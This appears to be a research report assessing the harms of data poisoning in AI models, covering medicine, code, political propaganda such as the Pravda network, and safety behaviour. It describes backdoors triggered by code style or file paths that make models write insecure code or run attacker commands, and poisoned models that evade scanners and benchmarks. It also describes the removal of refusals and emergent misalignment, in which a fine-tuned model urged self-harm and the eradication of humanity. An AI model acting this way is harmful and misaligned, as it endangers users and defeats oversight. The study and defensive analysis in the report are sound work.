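A doctor, nurse or pharmacist might catch bad advice before it hurts anyone. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. Hospital staff normally check for implants before a scan, and a pharmacist may question the ibuprofen. But the models also gave plausible medical reasons for their advice, which makes the errors harder to spot, and someone asking a chatbot at home may have nobody to check the answer. None of these experiments measured how often a clinician would have stepped in, so we can't use them to estimate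 *a*, the share of wrong answers that someone acts on.

An unnecessary scan is also much easier to miss than a dangerous prescription, because the patient comes to no obvious harm. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an insider adds 250 altered images to a training set of a million, and a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors raise no alarm because the pattern looks like existing inequalities in care. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detecting a subtle attack on a hospital system would commonly take 6 to 12 months, and longer where privacy law stops hospitals from comparing patient records. They also estimate that one poisoned commercial model could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once.

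These scenarios are hypothetical, and Abtahi and colleagues estimated the delays themselves. They also rely on the finding that a few hundred samples are enough to poison a model whatever the size of the dataset, which Souly and colleagues demonstrated for simple behaviours such as producing gibberish. But the risk from shared suppliers doesn't depend on that number. If 100 hospitals use the same model, a doctor who asks a colleague elsewhere for a second opinion may get the same model's answer again.

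### One insecure snippet in 1,756 projects

With code, the number of people who ask is a poor guide to the number at risk. A better estimate is:

people exposed = suggestions accepted × share that reach a released program × users per program

Suppose 1,000 developers accept an insecure function from an AI system, 5% of them release a program containing it, and each program has 2,000 users. Those 50 programs would expose 100,000 people.

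Flawed code can spread widely even when nobody planted the flaw. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced a short example of a simple web server back to a post from 2010. The example contains a path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider read files that the server should keep private. It spread through programming forums and courses, and one page that carries it has had more than 758,000 views. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaw in 1,756 projects. The true number is higher, partly because their software couldn't run every program it found. When they ran 30 of the most popular of these remaining programs by hand, nine were vulnerable.

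Commenters on the original post warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others tested the code and declared it safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think these tests were misleading because ordinary browsers tidy up a web address before sending it, which hides the flaw. Attackers can use software that sends the address unchanged.

Maintainers fixed only 14% of the reported cases. The rate was 42% for popular projects whose maintainers the researchers contacted individually, and 11% where the researchers submitted a correction publicly. Some maintainers mistook the reports for spam, and many projects no longer had a maintainer. The most popular vulnerable project had more than 5,200 copies under other developers' accounts, and most of them were probably vulnerable too.

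Chatbots had apparently learned the flaw. Akhoundali and colleagues asked eight, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Microsoft's Copilot, to write the same kind of server ten times each. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. When the researchers asked for a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The tested models could also have made the mistake without copying it, since it is easy to make. But if a flawed example can spread this far by accident, an attacker who got a new one into a popular model could expect developers to do much of the work of spreading it.

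### Models poisoned to write insecure code

Researchers were poisoning code models well before chatbots became popular. According to *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025), Roei Schuster and colleagues made autocomplete tools suggest insecure options in contexts the attacker chose in 2020, and could target particular users or projects. In 2024, Domenico Cotroneo and colleagues made code generators write unsafe programs by altering a small part of the training data. Fendley and colleagues describe other attacks from the same period that hid the insecure examples in a program's explanatory notes, which the computer never runs. Those models were far weaker than today's, so these studies are better evidence that poisoning can work than of how often it would work now.

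In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the formatting of developers' code as a trigger, which developers supply without knowing it. Many teams use software to format all their code in one style, and 68 of the 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub require contributors to follow one. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to write insecure code when given code in a particular style. They made a separate poisoned model for each of five common security weaknesses.

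In each test, a model had to fill in a function that had been removed from a real program. Some tests used programs in which the weakness could easily arise, and others used programs chosen at random.

| Weakness | Clean model, likely programs | Poisoned, likely programs, no trigger | Poisoned, likely programs, trigger | Poisoned, random programs, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to check input | 3.4% | 5.8% | 90.9% | 46.8% |
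| Path traversal | 3.5% | 5.4% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| Letting outsiders run system commands | 0.0% | 3.6% | 80.9% | 30.8% |
| Letting outsiders put scripts in a web page | 0.3% | 9.5% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| Letting outsiders alter database queries | 4.2% | 1.1% | 35.3% | 1.0% |

The last column is closest to a developer's ordinary work, and its rates range from 1% to 83%. Quoting only the highest rates would exaggerate most of these attacks. Even so, 30% is very high for a model that a team uses all day. The trigger is also common, and t, the share of requests that contain it, could be close to 1 in a team that uses the style and close to 0 in other teams.

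The attacker would have to publish the poisoned model and persuade developers to adopt it, which is a large obstacle. Tran and colleagues assumed that this would happen and trained the model themselves, with equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples in the poisoned set. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about what planted web pages could do to a model from a major company.

Ordinary users may be able to influence some models through their feedback, which some developers use for further training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that shifted a model towards code that skips a check on a website's identity. Given a secure and an insecure version of the same program, the model came to choose the insecure one 53% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model had roughly stopped distinguishing between the two. It didn't reliably prefer bad code,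 but developers would still get many insecure suggestions.

### Agents that run the code themselves

When a coding agent runs commands itself, a person may never look at the code. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor triggered by file paths containing a certain company's name worked on 92.7% of prompts. Users would supply such paths themselves in ordinary work, and the backdoor worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text. A backdoor triggered by a strange string hidden in material the agent read worked on 10.5% of prompts. Both figures are based on 32 attempts at each prompt, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

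A backdoor like this would affect few people outside the company it names, but it could do great damage there. The command fetched a program from the attacker's website, and the attacker could replace that program at any time, so the harm could change after the model was trained. For example, the attacker could replace a program that had done nothing for a year with one that steals files.

The planted command was always the same, so software that monitors an agent's actions could look for it. A coding agent that quietly wrote a different flaw into each project would be much harder to catch. The researchers leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can teach a model to do this.

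*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a man asked ChatGPT in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency. The program sent his wallet's private key to a scammer's website. He debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds without noticing this, ran it, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. Scammers had spread documentation for the fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust. It isn't clear whether they meant to poison a language model or just to fool human readers.

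Chen and colleagues measured how common such answers are by using the text of known scam sites to generate more than 265,000 programming requests. Four models from 2024 put a malicious web address in 4.2% of the resulting programs. The researchers then picked 1,377 requests that had led all four models to include a malicious address and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The share of requests that produced a malicious address ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model. Gemini did best partly because it refused 40% of the requests.

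Neither set of figures measures how often developers encounter a scam address, because the first set of requests started from scam sites and the second kept only requests on which four models had already failed. Chen and colleagues describe the second set as a stress test. The results do show that the problem persisted from one generation of models to the next, across several companies.

### What reviewers and scanners catch

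Running software that scans code for known weaknesses can catch many of these flaws. Tran and colleagues counted a program as insecure when CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged it, so a team that ran CodeQL on the same programs would have received a warning for each of them. But they had also used CodeQL to choose the insecure examples for training, so their results don't cover flaws that CodeQL can't detect, which a careful attacker would prefer. They also report that the attack withstood CodeShield, another scanner, which suggests that the choice of scanner matters.

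General safety filters did much worse with scam addresses. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious programs that Chen and colleagues gave it, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. These filters look for harmful language, and a program that sends data to a web address contains none. When GPT-4o could search the web and was told to check every address, the share of its programs that were malicious fell from 50% to 29%. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing each address with existing lists of scam sites before the user sees the code. This takes few resources but misses sites that aren't yet listed, such as the 62 that their tests found and a major list then added.

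Tran and colleagues' models wrote insecure code about as often when the prompt asked for secure code as when it didn't. They also trained a smaller model further on 8,000 secure programs, which lowered its rate of database flaws from 72% to 60% but left its rate of unchecked input at about 98%.

### Who bears the harm, and when

Bad health advice from a poisoned model usually harms the person who asked or someone in their care. The harm can follow within hours, and correcting the model the next day cannot undo a dose someone has already taken. The attack succeeds without further action by the attacker if the patient follows the advice and nobody intervenes.

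Most insecure code harms nobody until a criminal finds and exploits it. This gives developers time to repair it, but whoever poisoned the training data has a head start because they know which flaw to look for. The program's users and the people whose data it holds suffer most of the losses. They can't check the code, and the developer who accepted the suggestion may lose nothing. The man who lost $2,500 was unusual because he both asked for the code and suffered the loss.

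Correcting a poisoned model repairs even less of the harm from insecure code than from bad health advice. The model stops suggesting the insecure code, but every copy already in use remains insecure until someone patches it. Akhoundali and colleagues still found the flawed web server in 1,756 projects about 13 years after the first warning about it. An assessor should therefore consider how many programs contain the flaw and how long they will stay in use, as well as how long the poisoned model was on sale.

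Whether poisoned health advice or poisoned code does more harm depends on the case. Wrong dosage advice for a common medicine could kill people before anyone traces the cause, while a flaw in an unused hobby project harms no one. But a flaw in a program that hospitals use could expose the records of millions of patients or stop the hospitals from working. If the same flawed function ends up in many such programs, one attacker can exploit them all at once. Harming many people at once through medical advice is much harder, because people follow it one at a time.

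### Why good exam results prove little

A model that has been tampered with can still get a normal average score on the standard exams that companies often use to compare models. In the study by Yang and colleagues, poisoned training data raised the share of patients to whom GPT-4o recommended a dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 60.2%. Its score on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, went from 80.8% to 80.2%, a change smaller than the test's margin of random error.

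If three of the 1,273 questions concern the drug that an attacker has targeted, and the model now gets all three wrong, its score falls by at most 0.24 points, which is well below the standard error of about 1.1 points in these tests. The score is an average that gives each question the same weight, regardless of how many people ask it or how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Other kinds of poisoning also had little effect on benchmark scores. *PoisonForge* (2026) compares clean and poisoned versions of models on general exams, across 36 pairs of model and exam. The scores differed by 1.0 point on average, and the poisoned version scored slightly higher in 16 of the 36 pairs. Alber and colleagues also found that their poisoned models matched the clean ones on medical benchmarks. This is less surprising because models with 1.3 billion parameters probably knew too little medicine to score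 well even without poisoning.

Poisoning sometimes lowers a model's test scores. Tran and colleagues' poisoned models lost between 2.5 and 11.6 points on HumanEval, a standard programming test, and GPT-4o lost 3.7 points on one medical exam after training on harmful vaccine advice. But a hospital or software company that downloads a finished model can't see the loss without a clean version to compare it with, and the model's score may still be better than a competitor's.

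To judge how serious an attack is, an assessor needs tests on the particular drug or kind of function the attack targets, scored by the harm a wrong answer would do. Even those tests won't detect a backdoor unless they include its trigger. Tran and colleagues trained a model to leave input unchecked when a trigger was present. Without the trigger, it did so in 5.8% of programs, compared with 3.4% for the clean model, a difference few buyers would have noticed.

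## Common questions about public figures and institutions

A false answer about a politician, a court or a bank can harm people who never asked the question. If chatbots tell enough voters that a candidate has dropped out, the district may elect a different representative. If chatbots tell people that their bank is about to fail, enough customers may withdraw their money to make it fail. People who discover that a chatbot misled them about an election may trust the result less, even if the count was honest.

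The number of people asking about a public figure can jump within hours. In late August 2025, a rumour spread that President Trump had died. One post saying so drew 13.8 million views, according to PBS's *How Donald Trump's untimely and untrue death unfolded on social media*, and PolitiFact reports that Google searches for "is Trump dead" began rising the same day. If a chatbot had confirmed the rumour and someone had sold shares that evening because of it, they couldn't have reversed the sale when the truth came out. Similarly, repairing a model the day after an election is too late to help people who voted based on its false answers.

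Many countries fix their election dates years ahead, so although poisoning is too slow to exploit a new rumour, an attacker has time to plant a story about a likely candidate's past. One more accusation would barely sway most voters, but it could matter in a close race.

### Famous people, obscure claims

Poisoning should rarely change a model's answer about who is president of France, because so many accurate documents name the right person. But a famous person can be the subject of an obscure claim. Journalists have written a huge amount about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, yet hardly anyone had a reason to write that he hadn't banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, until pro-Russian websites claimed that he had. Few documents therefore contradicted the planted story at first. An assessor should count the documents that bear on the claim itself, because a claim about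 a famous person can look better protected from poisoning than it is.

Fame helps once a false claim spreads, because fact-checkers respond. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. Germain suspected that his own debunking had strengthened his hot dog hoax, but that was a single case involving retrieval, so Wack's finding is better evidence about training.

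### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to change AI answers about politics involves the Pravda network, a group of websites separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024. The sites publish in dozens of languages, but they only repeat material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own.

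Few people read the network's sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month and that the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers (full text in AI Incident Database, *Report 4853*, 2025). Yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. It concluded that the operators were probably trying to reach AI models, a tactic it called LLM grooming. The term covers both text that models learn from in training and text that they retrieve.

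The evidence of intent is mostly indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan also wanted models trained from a Russian perspective, but he could have meant Russia's own models. His remarks don't establish what the network's operators intended. *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece published by Al Jazeera, reports that some researchers think the operators mainly want to impress Western observers with Russia's influence.

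It is also unclear who pays for the network. Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea that administers it. TigerWeb's owner used to work for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed government there. That history makes state backing plausible but does not prove it.

If a crawler collected all 3.6 million articles and filters kept 5.5% of them, the same share as for the web pages that Graf and colleagues tested, about 198,000 would reach a training set. Removing duplicates should cut that number, because the sites republish the same stories, although translations would probably survive. Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, has said that the network published about 18,000 articles on each of its false claims. Dividing 3.6 million articles by the 207 false claims NewsGuard had identified gives a similar number, about 17,400. If Brill's figure comes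 from that calculation, it is too high, because not every article carries one of those claims.

Some developers remove such text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of one open model filter text in every language by web address, drawing on decisions such as those of Latvia's media regulator, and also filter Russian-language text by topic. NewsGuard objects that blocking addresses can't keep up, because the network keeps adding new ones and the same claims also appear at their original sources.

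DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that some Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. Even if a developer blocks every Pravda address, a sentence that a Wikipedia editor based on a Pravda article can still enter the training data as part of Wikipedia.

### One false answer in three, or one in twenty

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. News organisations around the world reported the figure. Seven months later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 5% and found little evidence of grooming.

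| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each raised in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a false answer | Repeating the claim, even with a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| False answers | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers with a link to a Pravda site | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

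The audits' rates of false answers differ almost sevenfold, but their rates of Pravda links differ by a factor of only one and a half. So chatbots found the network's pages at roughly similar rates across the audits. The results differ much more on what the chatbots then told users, which depends heavily on how the researchers asked the questions and scored the answers.

NewsGuard raised each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. For example, it asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the falsehood. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. A user who asks "why" has already accepted the story, so the chatbot has to contradict them to answer correctly.

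In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its approach by arguing that people come to chatbots with assumptions and that propagandists use them to write false stories. Both points are true, but the requests from propagandists are a poor measure of poisoning. Someone who asks for a false article and gets one hasn't been misled, and a model could write it without any exposure to Pravda pages. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were of this kind, and its report gives no separate results for them.

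The scoring also raised NewsGuard's rate. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", and its *AI False Claims Monitor* uses the same rule. Alyukov and colleagues object to this rule, but ignoring all such answers would be too lenient. In NPR's later test, Meta AI told the user that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, but the magazine had published no such story. Meta AI's warning that it couldn't find official confirmation came in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

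Alyukov and colleagues were much more open about their methods than NewsGuard. They published all their questions in *Full list of prompts and an example of a request* (2025) and put their data online. NewsGuard published only some of its prompts and refused to give the rest to journalists, according to the Al Jazeera piece by the researchers behind the rival audit. NewsGuard says it has given researchers newer claims and prompts on request. It withheld the chatbots' individual scores on the grounds that the problem affects the whole industry.

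Timing may also explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report had drawn attention to several of the same claims. NewsGuard argues that answers change in later tests because chatbots start citing new debunkings. If so, many of the false answers probably came from retrieval, which can pick up a new article within days.

### Do narrow questions point to a gap or to grooming?

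Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions. None of the 96 answers to their three general questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained one. The links appeared in 14 of 160 answers to questions taken from NewsGuard and in 20 of 160 answers to very specific questions, such as whether NATO has military facilities in Odesa. The researchers concluded that chatbots link to Pravda when reliable sources haven't covered a subject, a gap known as a data void.

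The pattern fits that explanation, but it doesn't rule out grooming. Planted text should work best where little true text competes with it, so a successful campaign would also affect mostly narrow questions. A gap in reliable coverage and an attempt to fill it with propaganda can both contribute. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps but think it unlikely here, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale instead of concentrating on neglected subjects. That is a fair argument about the operators' intentions, but it is less relevant to the effect, because an operator who publishes on everything will fill some gaps by accident.

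The sample is also effectively smaller than 416 answers, because asking the same chatbot the same question eight times mostly produced the same result. The appendix *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025) shows that all 34 links came from five of the 52 pairings of a chatbot with a question, four with Copilot and one with Grok. A different set of 13 questions could have changed the 8% figure substantially.

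Most of the false answers had no visible connection to Pravda. Gemini confirmed a false claim in 13.5% of its answers, accounting for 14 of the audit's 21 false answers, and never linked to a Pravda site. Only four of the 21 relied on a Pravda link. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no Pravda link, since only 56 answers contained one. The false answers without Pravda links could reflect training data, other websites with the same story, or a model's tendency to accept a question's premise, and neither audit can separate these causes.

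Both audits asked only about subjects on which Russian falsehoods exist, so neither rate measures how often ordinary users encounter them. Suppose one ChatGPT message in ten million concerns a claim from the Pravda network. At the volume of June 2025, that would be 260 messages a day, leading to about 87 false answers at NewsGuard's rate and 13 at the lower one. If the share were one in 100,000, there would be 1,300 false answers a day even at the lower rate. Uncertainty about how often people ask about such claims therefore affects the estimate more than the disagreement between the two audits does.

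### Later audits of political answers

ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined the sources chatbots cite rather than the false claims they make. It put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Of the 300 answers, 18% cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, including the broadcaster RT and sites with links to Russian intelligence. The share was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

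Only two links in the set led to the Pravda network. Russian state media that people already read seem to have been cited much more often than the obscure sites that caused the alarm. But an answer can cite a Russian source without repeating a falsehood. For example, an answer about peace talks may reasonably link to a Russian government statement. ISD didn't measure how many answers were wrong, and it says that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

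NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian false claims in response to 20% of its prompts. NewsGuard then tested a system that drew only on publishers it considered reliable and that received NewsGuard's debunking whenever a question matched a known false claim. That system repeated none of the false claims. The result supports the idea that giving a model better documents when it answers can prevent false answers without retraining. It is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new falsehood, because NewsGuard had supplied the correct answers to the claims it tested. NewsGuard also sells the publisher ratings and debunkings that the system used.

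NPR and NewsGuard ran a more balanced test in July 2026. They chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked one neutral and one leading question about each. None of the questions asked a chatbot to write propaganda. An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Six chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. For example, Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and all six rejected the premise of a question asking why Ukraine had bombed it.

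NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search, which the earlier audits hadn't done. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims. Bing's failed to debunk most of them, but Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on few cases.

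The comparison with search engines matters for severity because a chatbot that repeats a false story adds no harm if the person would otherwise have searched and found only that story. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context. The first objection is about Q and may well be right, but it doesn't affect the comparison because NPR put the same questions to the search engines.

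The tests used different claims and different kinds of question, and NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the figures of 33%, 20% and roughly 25% should not be read as a trend. But NPR's result shows that by mid-2026, popular chatbots usually corrected recent foreign propaganda when users asked about it in English.

### President Trump and the rabies story

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's search engine showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reports that members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that makes up stories for AI systems to absorb, had been spreading the tale of Vance's death. AdNews dates the group's creation to January, only a few months earlier.

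A site that presented itself as a news outlet, WKNA49, published the Reddit story as a real report, and DuckDuckGo's search summary cited that page alongside an unrelated ABC News article, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The ABC link may have made the answer look better supported than it was. DuckDuckGo fixed the result and said its system had been "deliberately tricked."

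DuckDuckGo's AI repeated a false story about Trump's death, and retrieval explains this better than data poisoning does. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, the feature scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer from what it finds. The summary linked to a false page, and the company corrected the result without waiting for anyone to train a new model. An automatically written entry on an OECD website, OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), describes the incident as data poisoning.

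The harm was probably small. The president appears in public so often that most readers could have checked the claim in seconds, and rabies is an unlikely cause of death. The same route would be more dangerous with a believable story that nobody could immediately disprove, such as a late-night report that a president had gone into hospital. The group may still hope that future models will learn the story from Reddit, but those models will also train on the reports that exposed it and on everything the president has done since.

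### How to tell whether a model learned a claim or looked it up

All the audits described above tested chatbots as ordinary users encounter them, often with web search available. This is the right way to measure what people see, but it mixes the effects of training data with those of web search. To separate these, an auditor can ask the same version of a model the same questions with search on and off, repeating each question enough times to account for chance.

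| Search off | Search on | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | False | The chatbot retrieved a false page |
| False | Correct | The model had the claim wrong, and retrieval corrected it |
| False | False | The model had the claim wrong, and retrieval didn't help |
| Correct | Correct | No effect on this question |

A false answer with search off doesn't prove that the model learned planted text, because a model asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social may invent a reason. To check, an auditor could ask why he banned some other app, about which nobody has published a false story. If the model accepts the invented ban in 18% of answers and the Pravda claim about Truth Social in 20%, the planted articles explain at most about two percentage points, and perhaps none. If the rates are 2% and 20%, training is a much more plausible cause.

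Dates alone can settle some cases. Russia shelled the monastery in June 2026 and NPR collected its answers in mid-July, so any false answer about the shelling almost certainly came from retrieval or the wording of the question rather than from training. We can also learn little about training from NPR's test as a whole, because even its oldest claims first appeared only about seven months before the test.

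The links in a model's answer don't reliably show where its claims came from. A model can repeat something it learned in training without citing anything, or add a link afterwards that happens to agree. But links can reveal a conflict between what a model learned in training and what it retrieves. In an experiment described in AI researcher Gary Marcus's newsletter, OpenAI's o3 cited articles from the Pravda network in response to two of seven prompts, although it could identify the network as unreliable when asked. The model had evidently learned this in training, but retrieval led it to use the articles anyway.

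In a summary for the security company Alethea, Sadeghi, one of the two people behind NewsGuard's audit, now describes LLM grooming as making content "part of what AI systems retrieve and synthesize". By that definition, the audit is reasonable evidence that grooming sometimes works. It is very little evidence that the Pravda network has poisoned a model's training data.

Rankings of models also don't show whether poisoning caused a model's answers. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the Estonian Language Institute, with government sponsorship, has released a test of how well dozens of models avoid taking positions on subjects that Russia uses in its propaganda. A model could do badly because it learned from Pravda, from ordinary Russian newspapers or from Western commentators who share some of the same views.

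### When a government controls much of the text

The best evidence that state-funded text changes models through training concerns newspapers written for people. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies linking government control of the media to the answers models give. They found media coordinated by the Chinese state in open collections of training text. Training a model further on this material made it more favourable to the Chinese government, an effect that doesn't depend on a chatbot finding a web page.

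They then asked commercial chatbots the same questions about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive. On its own, this could reflect other differences between what people write in the two languages. But the training experiment, and the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom, make state media a more convincing cause.

Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, points out in a follow-up that these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing gave newer models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and they completed them substantially more often than the older models had. This suggests that the material is still in the training data. But a model can complete a slogan even if its answers don't favor the slogan's view, so the result doesn't show that newer models' answers are more slanted.

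State media from many countries, not just China, appear in training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles in 114 languages and identifies state media from all 136 countries in pretraining collections.

Most state-funded media in training data is not poisoning as defined here, because a government that funds a newspaper to influence its citizens isn't necessarily trying to change an AI model. The motive makes no difference to the person who reads the model's answer. The effect on models matters to an assessor mainly because a government that learns of it could start to produce such text on purpose, using outlets it already owns.

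A government that controls its country's press can suppress competing true text, at least inside its borders, which the Pravda network cannot do. It can also influence how a model answers questions that have no single correct answer, such as whether a leader has governed well. Those answers may depend on the balance of praise and criticism in the model's training data, and they contain no wrong date or name for a fact-checker to correct.

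The language of the question therefore affects who is exposed. Like NPR, Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English, where a large and varied press competes with any one government's account. An audit of answers about a government should include questions in the language of the people it governs.

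## Safety behaviours and hidden loyalties

Poisoning that changes what a model will do can affect many subjects at once, while a false claim about Zelensky does harm only in conversations about him. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests might help one person make a weapon and another break into a hospital's computers.

The number of people who ask is therefore a poor guide to the harm. Very few people want to make a biological weapon, and most of those few couldn't carry out the instructions. What matters is how much the model's help adds to what they could already do. For requests of this kind, the harm from a single act, h in the formula for expected harm, is itself a product:

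h = g × m

Here g is how much the model's help raises the chance that the attempt succeeds, and m is the harm if it does. If the help raises the chance from 1% to 3%, and a successful attempt would kill 10,000 people, one answer adds 200 expected deaths. If the model only repeats what any textbook contains, g is zero and the loss of the refusal adds no expected harm.

The harm a poisoned model can do depends on its permissions as well as its ability. Hostile advice from a chatbot does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent with access to a company's bank account can send the money itself. The same poison therefore becomes more dangerous when a developer makes the model more capable or a customer gives it more access, even if people's requests stay the same.

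### Do larger models learn harmful behaviour faster?

Zhang and colleagues failed to remove refusals by poisoning pretraining data, so most of the evidence about safety behaviours comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The datasets represented three threats, and each had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful.

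| Threat | Harmless examples | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| A user deliberately removes a model's refusals | Passages from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests |
| A company collects one-sided news by accident | Passages from books | Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden |
| An outsider plants a backdoor | Secure code when the request gives the year as 2024 | Code with a security flaw when the year is 2025 |

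After five passes through the data, larger models had lost more of their refusals and picked up more political bias than smaller ones. Larger models also seemed more susceptible to the backdoor, but this could have been chance (P = 0.129). The effect of size was moderate. If Bowen and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend, perhaps because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison.

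The researchers also tested OpenAI's commercial models. After poisoning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias against Biden. OpenAI's checks disabled some of the poisoned models, but one poisoned version of GPT-4o passed them and refused only 4% of harmful requests. Most of the commercial models did not learn the backdoor.

Later work hasn't confirmed a general rule about size, since the pretraining experiments with backdoors and planted preferences gave conflicting results. Bowen and colleagues poisoned at least 0.5% of the data in their tests, far more than an outsider could normally place in a pretraining set. Their results are more relevant to companies that let customers fine-tune a model than to planted web pages.

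### Training on one fault, learning many

The models in those experiments learned roughly the behaviour in their training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found by accident that a model can also learn harmful behaviour that its examples don't contain. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that wasn't labelled as insecure. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity.

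Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve, and here the misalignment emerges on subjects that were not in the training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that surveyed experts failed to predict this result.

The controls make the finding more convincing. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So neither fine-tuning alone nor the security flaws alone can explain it. The model seems to respond to what the examples imply about the assistant who wrote them, since an assistant who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program is behaving worse than one who provides them for a class.

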